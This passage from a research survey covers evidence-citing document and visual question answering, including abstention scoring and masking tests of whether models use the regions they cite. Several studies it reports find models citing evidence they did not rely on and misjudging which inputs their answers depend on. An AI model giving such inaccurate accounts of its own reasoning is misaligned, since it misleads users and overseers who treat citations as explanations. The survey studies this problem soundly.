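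| Medical papers, three pages | 37.2% / 5.6% | 54.1% / 65.6% | 50.6% / 49.3% |

LAT learned to locate evidence from far less data than the VISA model. Its large advantage on single Wikipedia pages is less certain, because in the original VISA results a 7-billion-parameter model got 54.2% of boxes correct, not 28.3%. On medical papers, the VISA model was better at both answers and boxes. These totals don't measure how well LAT recognizes missing answers.

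### Separate scores in M-GroSE

Another approach is to report an NA score and a citation score separately. *Beyond Text* (Jang and Kong, 2026) describes M-GroSE, an evaluation method from LG AI Research. It accompanies *VinQA*, a dataset whose long answers include figures, tables and other visual elements between sentences. The test set has 1,605 questions, some unanswerable.

M-GroSE grades replies to answerable questions for relevance, completeness and faithfulness. For unanswerable questions, it reports unanswerability F1, a form of the abstention F1 described earlier. Visual source F1 measures whether the reply cites the right visual elements. A program detects these elements beforehand, so the model chooses from a supplied set instead of writing coordinates.

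Separate scores show whether a model is bad at NA or at citations, and an empty citation that raises one score can't hide a weakness in the other. But because they are averaged separately, they don't show how often both parts of a reply are right. Visual source F1 also covers only visual elements, so it doesn't test whether a model can cite a supporting paragraph.

Training on VinQA raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average M-GroSE score from about 2 to 3.3. The best commercial models tested scored roughly 3.5 to 3.6. Those included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old. When the model read whole page images, training also raised a judge's rating of where it placed its visual citations from 4.24 to 4.77 out of 5.

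### Other ways to mark a missing answer

No published benchmark appears to require the literal reply "NA" together with a region reference. The closest equivalents use other wording or an empty box. In DocAttriBench's evidence-only task, De Grandis and colleagues tell models to return an empty box if they can't find the answer. Every question in that benchmark has an answer, so an empty box is always a miss. Returning one is still more honest than guessing, and it adds no false box to the count.

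*VISTAQA* (2026) requires pixel-level evidence, which can follow an object's shape more closely than a rectangle can. It scores free-form answers and evidence jointly across six tasks and includes scenarios designed to test hallucination. Even the strongest models tested had difficulty matching their answers to the correct evidence.

DocScope's published results cover models only up to spring 2026. *VELD-QA* includes newer models but grades only their answers. When given the annotated supporting pages, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 81.7% accuracy and GPT-6 Astra 80.2%. When given the whole document, they reached 79.1% and 75.4%. Because people have already marked the supporting elements, researchers could use the same questions to score these models' citations.

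## Whether models use the regions they cite

A model that answers "$4.8 million" and boxes the revenue row as evidence may have taken the number from the chairman's letter, or memorized it from a news story in its training data. The citation scores in the previous sections would be the same as if it had read the number from the row.

An auditor who checks every figure only needs the cited region to support the answer. Whether the model used that region matters more to someone who treats the citation as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. If the company restates its 2024 revenue as $4.5 million, a model that reads the row will change its answer, but one that remembers the old figure may repeat it and still draw a box around the row.

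An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer, a definition that *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) credits to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). Wallat and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to citations in text retrieval. Their point, as *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, is that a citation can support a statement without being the source the model relied on.

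### Hiding the region, or everything else

Researchers can test whether a model uses the region it cites by covering parts of the page and repeating the question. To test whether the region is necessary, they record the model's answer and the box it cites, paint over the box, and ask again. If the answer changes, it probably depended on something in the box. To test whether the region is sufficient, they paint over everything except the box. If the answer stays the same, the box contains enough for the model to produce it.

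A region can pass one test and fail the other. The revenue row without its year headings may be necessary but insufficient, because the row alone doesn't show which number is for 2024. If the chairman's letter repeats the figure, the revenue table is sufficient but unnecessary.

Some methods for explaining image models combine the two tests in one score. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, write the score of a set of regions X, chosen from all the regions U, as

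F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U without X),

where G is the strength of the model's response, such as the probability it gives to "$4.8 million". Suppose this probability is 0.80 with the whole page visible, 0.70 with only the table visible, and 0.20 with only the table hidden. The table scores 0.70 + 0.80 − 0.20 = 1.30. If the letter repeats the figure, hiding the table might lower the probability only to 0.76, and the table's score would fall to 0.74 although the table itself is unchanged.

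### An example with 100 answers

Suppose a model correctly answers 100 questions about annual reports and cites one region for each. A program then repeats all the questions with different parts of the files hidden.

| What the program hides | Answers that become wrong |
|---|---|
| The cited region | 30 |
| A region of the same size elsewhere on the page | 12 |
| The cited region and every copy of the fact | 55 |
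| Every page | 80 |

The second row is a control. Models rarely see pages with black rectangles in training, so a rectangle anywhere on the page can change the answer. The 18-point difference between the first two rows estimates how much more the answers depend on the cited regions than on other parts of the page. The control rectangles should cover printed text, because a rectangle in an empty margin hides nothing.

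Because both rows come from the same questions, the margin of error depends on how many answers changed in only one of the two conditions. Suppose 21 became wrong only when the cited region was hidden and 3 only under the control. With b = 21, c = 3 and n = 100, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n,

or 9 points. A test with 100 answers can therefore detect a gap of 18 points but would probably miss one of five.

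The last two rows help explain why 70 answers stayed the same when the cited region was hidden. If an answer that changes when less is hidden also changes when more is hidden, 25 of those 70 depended on a fact that appears elsewhere in the file. Another 25 depended on something else in the file, perhaps a copy that the program missed. The model didn't need the file for the remaining 20, because it knew or guessed the answer.

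These 20 answers also affect the sufficiency test. If 75 answers stay the same when the model sees only the cited region, and those 75 include the 20, then the region was enough for 55 of the 80 answers that needed the file, or 69%.

Masking a page also makes the question unanswerable if that page had the only copy of the fact. The best reply is then NA. This test counts both NA and an invented answer as changes, but a benchmark could measure abstention from the same runs by counting the two separately.

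### Small video models

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran the necessity test on models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They trained the models to answer questions about videos in steps, citing a time span and a box as evidence for each step. They then blacked out the boxes each model cited and, in a separate run, boxes of the same size at random positions on the same frames.

The CLEVRER videos show simulated objects colliding. NExT-QA uses real videos, with questions such as what a baby does as a dog walks away. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong for four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

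| Training | CLEVRER, cited boxes hidden | CLEVRER, other boxes hidden | NExT-QA, cited boxes hidden | NExT-QA, other boxes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from both sets | 16.5% | 7.7% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Both sets, then reinforcement learning | 7.8% | 3.6% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| NExT-QA, then reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 3.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| CLEVRER, then reinforcement learning | 8.8% | 3.6% | 8.5% | 7.0% |

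On CLEVRER, hiding the cited boxes broke about twice as many answers as hiding other boxes. On NExT-QA, it made almost no difference for the models trained on those videos.

The answers hardly depended on the particular boxes the models cited, partly because the same evidence appears in many frames. The models saw 16 frames of each video, and a NExT-QA citation covered about two of them, while the person or object it named was visible in 14. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy hid the named people and objects in every frame, 10.2% of correct answers became wrong, compared with 5.5% when they hid equal areas elsewhere, so the answers did depend on what the models named.

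The answer format also makes the NExT-QA effect look small. The models judged each of five options separately, so the correct reply was "no" four times out of five. Hiding a box rarely turns a correct "no" into a "yes", and about 71% of correct answers stayed correct even when the whole video was black. But where the correct reply was "yes", the gap between hiding cited boxes and hiding random ones was still only 0.7 points, compared with 5.0 on CLEVRER.

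Badly drawn boxes don't explain the result either, because the gap stayed between −0.1 and 1.1 points among answers whose boxes all matched an automatic detector. The detector agreed with 60% to 62% of the NExT-QA boxes, compared with 17% to 19% of random boxes. The researchers say the boxes pass a grounding check, but a person who examined 301 of them found only 52% on the right thing.

The larger effect on CLEVRER doesn't show that citing helped the models answer, because the original model, which cites nothing, also depended on the annotated evidence, with a gap of 6.3 points. The trained models learned to point at objects that matter to the answer, which is useful to a reader, but they might have relied on those objects anyway.

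### Documents that repeat a fact

Repetition is common in documents too. Yuan and colleagues examined 154 questions from MMLongBench-Doc and found that for 19.5% of them, the answer also appeared outside the annotated evidence. In a larger sample that included the questions used to develop their method, this was true of 14 of 26 questions about financial reports. A language model labeled the copies, and two people who reviewed a sample found that it had missed some, so the overall rate may be closer to a third.

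They then tested four models on questions whose evidence the program could find and hide. Each model received six pages, and the program covered either the annotated evidence or every known statement of the fact. The table shows the share of correct answers that stayed correct. The first two results columns are for facts with copies, and the last is for facts without a known copy.

| Model | Questions with copies | Annotated evidence hidden | Every known copy hidden | No copy, evidence hidden |
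|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

GPT-6.1 Sol kept 30 of its 32 correct answers when the program hid the annotated evidence, but only 17 when it hid every known copy of the fact. At least 13 answers therefore depended on the fact being visible in the document, though the test can't show which copy the model read. A researcher who hid only the annotated evidence might wrongly conclude that the model ignored the document.

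Some answers stayed correct because the program hadn't hidden all the evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol still correctly answered 19 questions that it couldn't answer without the document and whose evidence had no known copy. For 14 of them, the fact was still somewhere on the pages. Stronger models may be better at finding the remaining evidence, so a high rate of answers that stay correct is only weak evidence that they answer from memory.

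Repeated facts also cause problems for EVICT, a method by Kotte (2026) that hides the region a model cites and withholds any answer that stays the same. Yuan and colleagues point out that if Qwen2.5-VL-7B always cited the annotated evidence, EVICT would withhold 86% of its correct answers about facts with copies and 16% of its other correct answers. Yet a figure that appears in both the audited table and the chairman's letter is, if anything, safer to report. Kotte lists duplicated evidence as a known failure of the method.

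Hiding the copies as well requires finding them first. This search can be automated: a vision-language model writes down the fact that a region provides, a program searches the file for other places that might state it, and the model checks each one. Hiding everything this method found lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's survival rate from 86.2% to 37.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 93.8% to 68.8%, although the method found only about 55% of the pages with copies. Hiding every block of text that contained the figure removed at least as many answers, but it covered three times the area, and only 27% of the extra blocks were real copies.

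### Answering from part of a page

In *Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision–Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering*, Hormazábal, Cerezo-Costas and Karatzas (2025) ran a sufficiency test on documents. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to explain where on a page to find the answer. A program compared the explanation with each cell of a 50-cell grid, kept the 15 most similar cells and blacked out the rest. The model then answered from the remaining cells.

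With a small margin around the kept cells, 74.5% of answers exactly matched the reference, compared with 71.2% for the full page. Without the margin, the figure fell to 66.7%, probably because cell edges cut through some answers. The kept cells were therefore usually enough, but the researchers didn't test 15 random cells, so it is unclear how much the explanation contributed to the choice.

The program selected these cells, so the result doesn't show whether a model's own citations are sufficient. It does suggest that a document assistant could write its final answer from the cited region alone. At that stage, the assistant couldn't read the number elsewhere on the page, though it might still remember it. The extra steps raised the average time per question from 7.2 to 17.5 seconds.

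### Zooming in on photographs

Some models zoom in on parts of an image while they reason, and the enlarged crops appear to show what the models used. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained.

They replaced each crop with one from the wrong part of the photograph and left the written reasoning unchanged. In a separate test, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the reasoning. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two sets of high-resolution images.

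| Model | V\* Bench, wrong crops | V\* Bench, wrong text | HR-Bench 4K, wrong crops | HR-Bench 4K, wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.05 | −13.09 | −0.75 | −13.25 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.64 | −8.20 | −0.14 | −4.51 |
| The researchers' model | −3.66 | −17.80 | −0.63 | −17.80 |

Liu, Pan and colleagues replaced the image crops that DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner had zoomed in on, kept the written reasoning fixed, and concluded that the models largely ignore the crops. That conclusion is too strong, because the fixed reasoning keeps whatever the model had already learned from the correct crop. If the model zoomed in on a sign and wrote "the sign is red", those words remain after the crop is replaced. Welch and colleagues found something similar when reasoning had settled an answer before the model wrote it. The models could also still see the original photograph.

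The test does show that the crops added little once the reasoning was written. To find out whether a crop influenced the reasoning, one would have to replace it as soon as the model zooms in and have the model regenerate everything after that point. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy avoid this problem by running the model from the start on the altered video.

The crops also often failed to contain the evidence. GPT-4o could answer the V\* Bench question from the crop alone for 59.4% of DeepEyes's crops and 41.0% of Pixel-Reasoner's. Because a different model did the answering, this test measures whether the crops support an answer, not whether DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner used them.

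### An agent that examines X-rays

*Learning to Seek Evidence* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that estimates the probability of a finding, such as a collapsed lung, from a chest X-ray. It uses a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and can call a separate tool for evidence. In 77 cases where the agent had adopted the tool's evidence, the researchers masked the corresponding region and ran the agent again.

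Huang and colleagues scored the agent's estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). A lower score is better. The score rose from 0.441 to 0.470, and they take this increase as confirmation that the agent's decisions depend on the evidence.

The result doesn't justify that conclusion. An agent that always answered 50% would score 0.25, so this one was doing badly before anything was masked. The researchers also report no margin of error and no control with an equal area masked elsewhere. The control matters because, when they tested the tool by itself, masking expert-marked regions lowered its score by 0.133, but masking random regions also lowered it by 0.084.

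It is also unclear how the masked region affected the decision. The paper describes the tested version's evidence score as coming from a "non-visual source". When the researchers masked the tool's preferred region, its score didn't change, because the tool moved to the next most promising region.

### Asking models what they used

A simpler approach would be to ask the model which evidence its answer depends on. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) checked such reports against behaviour in ten models. Eight were open models with 2 to 35 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The tests withheld whole inputs, such as a film's poster or plot summary, rather than regions.

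When the models had both a film's plot and its poster, they said which genres they would have chosen from each alone. The researchers then tested them with each input alone. The models' reports implied that only the plot was enough to reproduce the answer for 48.8% of the films, and that neither input alone was enough for 14.3%. In the tests, these figures were 25.5% and 38.0%.

The models also had to predict whether a missing input would change their answer. For films, the median predicted rate of change across combinations of model and missing input was 9.6%, but the median actual rate was 70.1%. Over all four tasks, the actual rate was higher than the predicted rate in 78 of 80 settings, and in the other two no answers changed. The prompt included a hint that repeating an answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this hint for two models raised their median predicted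 rate for films from 10.3% to 32.0%, so the wording explains part of the gap.

This also tests abstention. When a model marked its input as insufficient, it was usually right, since restoring the other input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of those film cases. But it marked the input as insufficient for a median of only 13.9% of the answers that did change.

Models were much better at identifying where the evidence was. For 55 driving questions, the researchers divided six camera views into two groups, only one of which contained the annotated evidence. When a model named a single group, it was the right one 97.3% of the time. Javadov and colleagues caution that a model can name the right group even if its answer didn't depend on that group. Likewise, a document assistant may be able to point to the right table but not to say whether its answer came from there.

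### The missing test for frontier models

The tests cover different materials and model sizes, and only some examine regions that the model itself selected.

| Study | Material | Models | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy | Video | 2–3 billion parameters | Boxes cited by the model |
| Yuan and colleagues | Documents | 4–8 billion, and GPT-6.1 Sol | Evidence marked by annotators |
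| Hormazábal and colleagues | Document pages | 3 billion | Everything outside cells chosen by a program |
| Liu, Pan and colleagues | Photographs | 7 billion for their own model | Crops chosen by the model |
| Huang and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 3 billion | Regions from an external tool |
| Javadov and colleagues | Films, problems and driving scenes | 2–35 billion, and two closed models | Whole inputs |

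A limited search found no study that hid the regions a frontier model had cited in a document and measured whether its answers changed. Yuan and colleagues ran the closest test, on GPT-6.1 Sol, but they hid the evidence that annotators had marked. They also hid Qwen2.5-VL-7B's own boxes, but drew no conclusion because only 18% of the 99 usable boxes overlapped any statement of the relevant fact.

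Such a test would need no new annotation. A researcher could repeat the DocScope questions twice, once with the boxes GPT-5.4 drew hidden and once with an equal area of text elsewhere hidden. GPT-5.4 answered roughly 450 DocScope questions correctly. If hiding boxes changed answers about as often as in the CLEVRER tests, the difference between the two runs would have a margin of error of three to four percentage points. To interpret a small difference, the researcher would also have to hide any other copies of the evidence.

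### Whether training for correct boxes helps

Training can improve a model's boxes without changing how it answers. When De Grandis and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, its boxes improved greatly but its answer accuracy hardly changed. The model evidently hadn't needed to draw the right box to answer correctly. It may have read the right table both before and after training and only learned to report its location. In that case its citations became more faithful, but box scores alone can't confirm this.

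The video results show how training can teach a model to cite evidence without teaching it to use that evidence. A larger model that had seen the correct answer wrote the reasoning steps for the NExT-QA training examples, and a detector supplied the boxes. The same steps and boxes appeared both with a correct option, answered "yes", and with a wrong option, answered "no". In 92 of 100 examples the researchers checked, the steps only located or described things and never addressed the cause the question asked about.

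Box accuracy also didn't track the size of the effect. For the model trained on both video sets, the share of CLEVRER boxes in the right place barely changed after reinforcement learning, from 78% to 77%, but the gap between the effects of hiding cited boxes and hiding other boxes fell from 8.9 to 4.2 points. The model had become less sensitive to hidden boxes in general, so the cited boxes still mattered about twice as much as the others.

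Liu, Pan and colleagues rewarded their model for useful evidence instead of for matching boxes. The model earned a bonus only if a second model could answer correctly from the first model's crops alone, and smaller crops earned a larger bonus. Without the size rule, the model learned to crop very large areas, sometimes the entire photograph. With both rules, its crops were sufficient for 75.9% of the V\* Bench questions, compared with 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner, the model it builds on.

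The evidence that it also used the crops more is weaker. Wrong crops lowered its accuracy by 3.66 points, compared with 1.64 for Pixel-Reasoner, but the published percentages imply net losses of only seven answers out of 191 and three out of 183. Wrong text also lowered accuracy about twice as much as before, so the crops still had about a fifth of the effect of the text. On HR-Bench 4K, replacing the crops made no significant difference overall.

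Another approach is to train on images with the evidence removed. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) selects questions whose answers depend on the image and masks the patches that matter most, so that training can discourage answers based on language patterns instead of the image. For documents, this would work only if the masks also covered every other place where the answer appears. Otherwise, if the revenue table were masked but the chairman's letter still gave the figure of $4.8 million, a model that read it there could be penalized for an answer that the file still supports.
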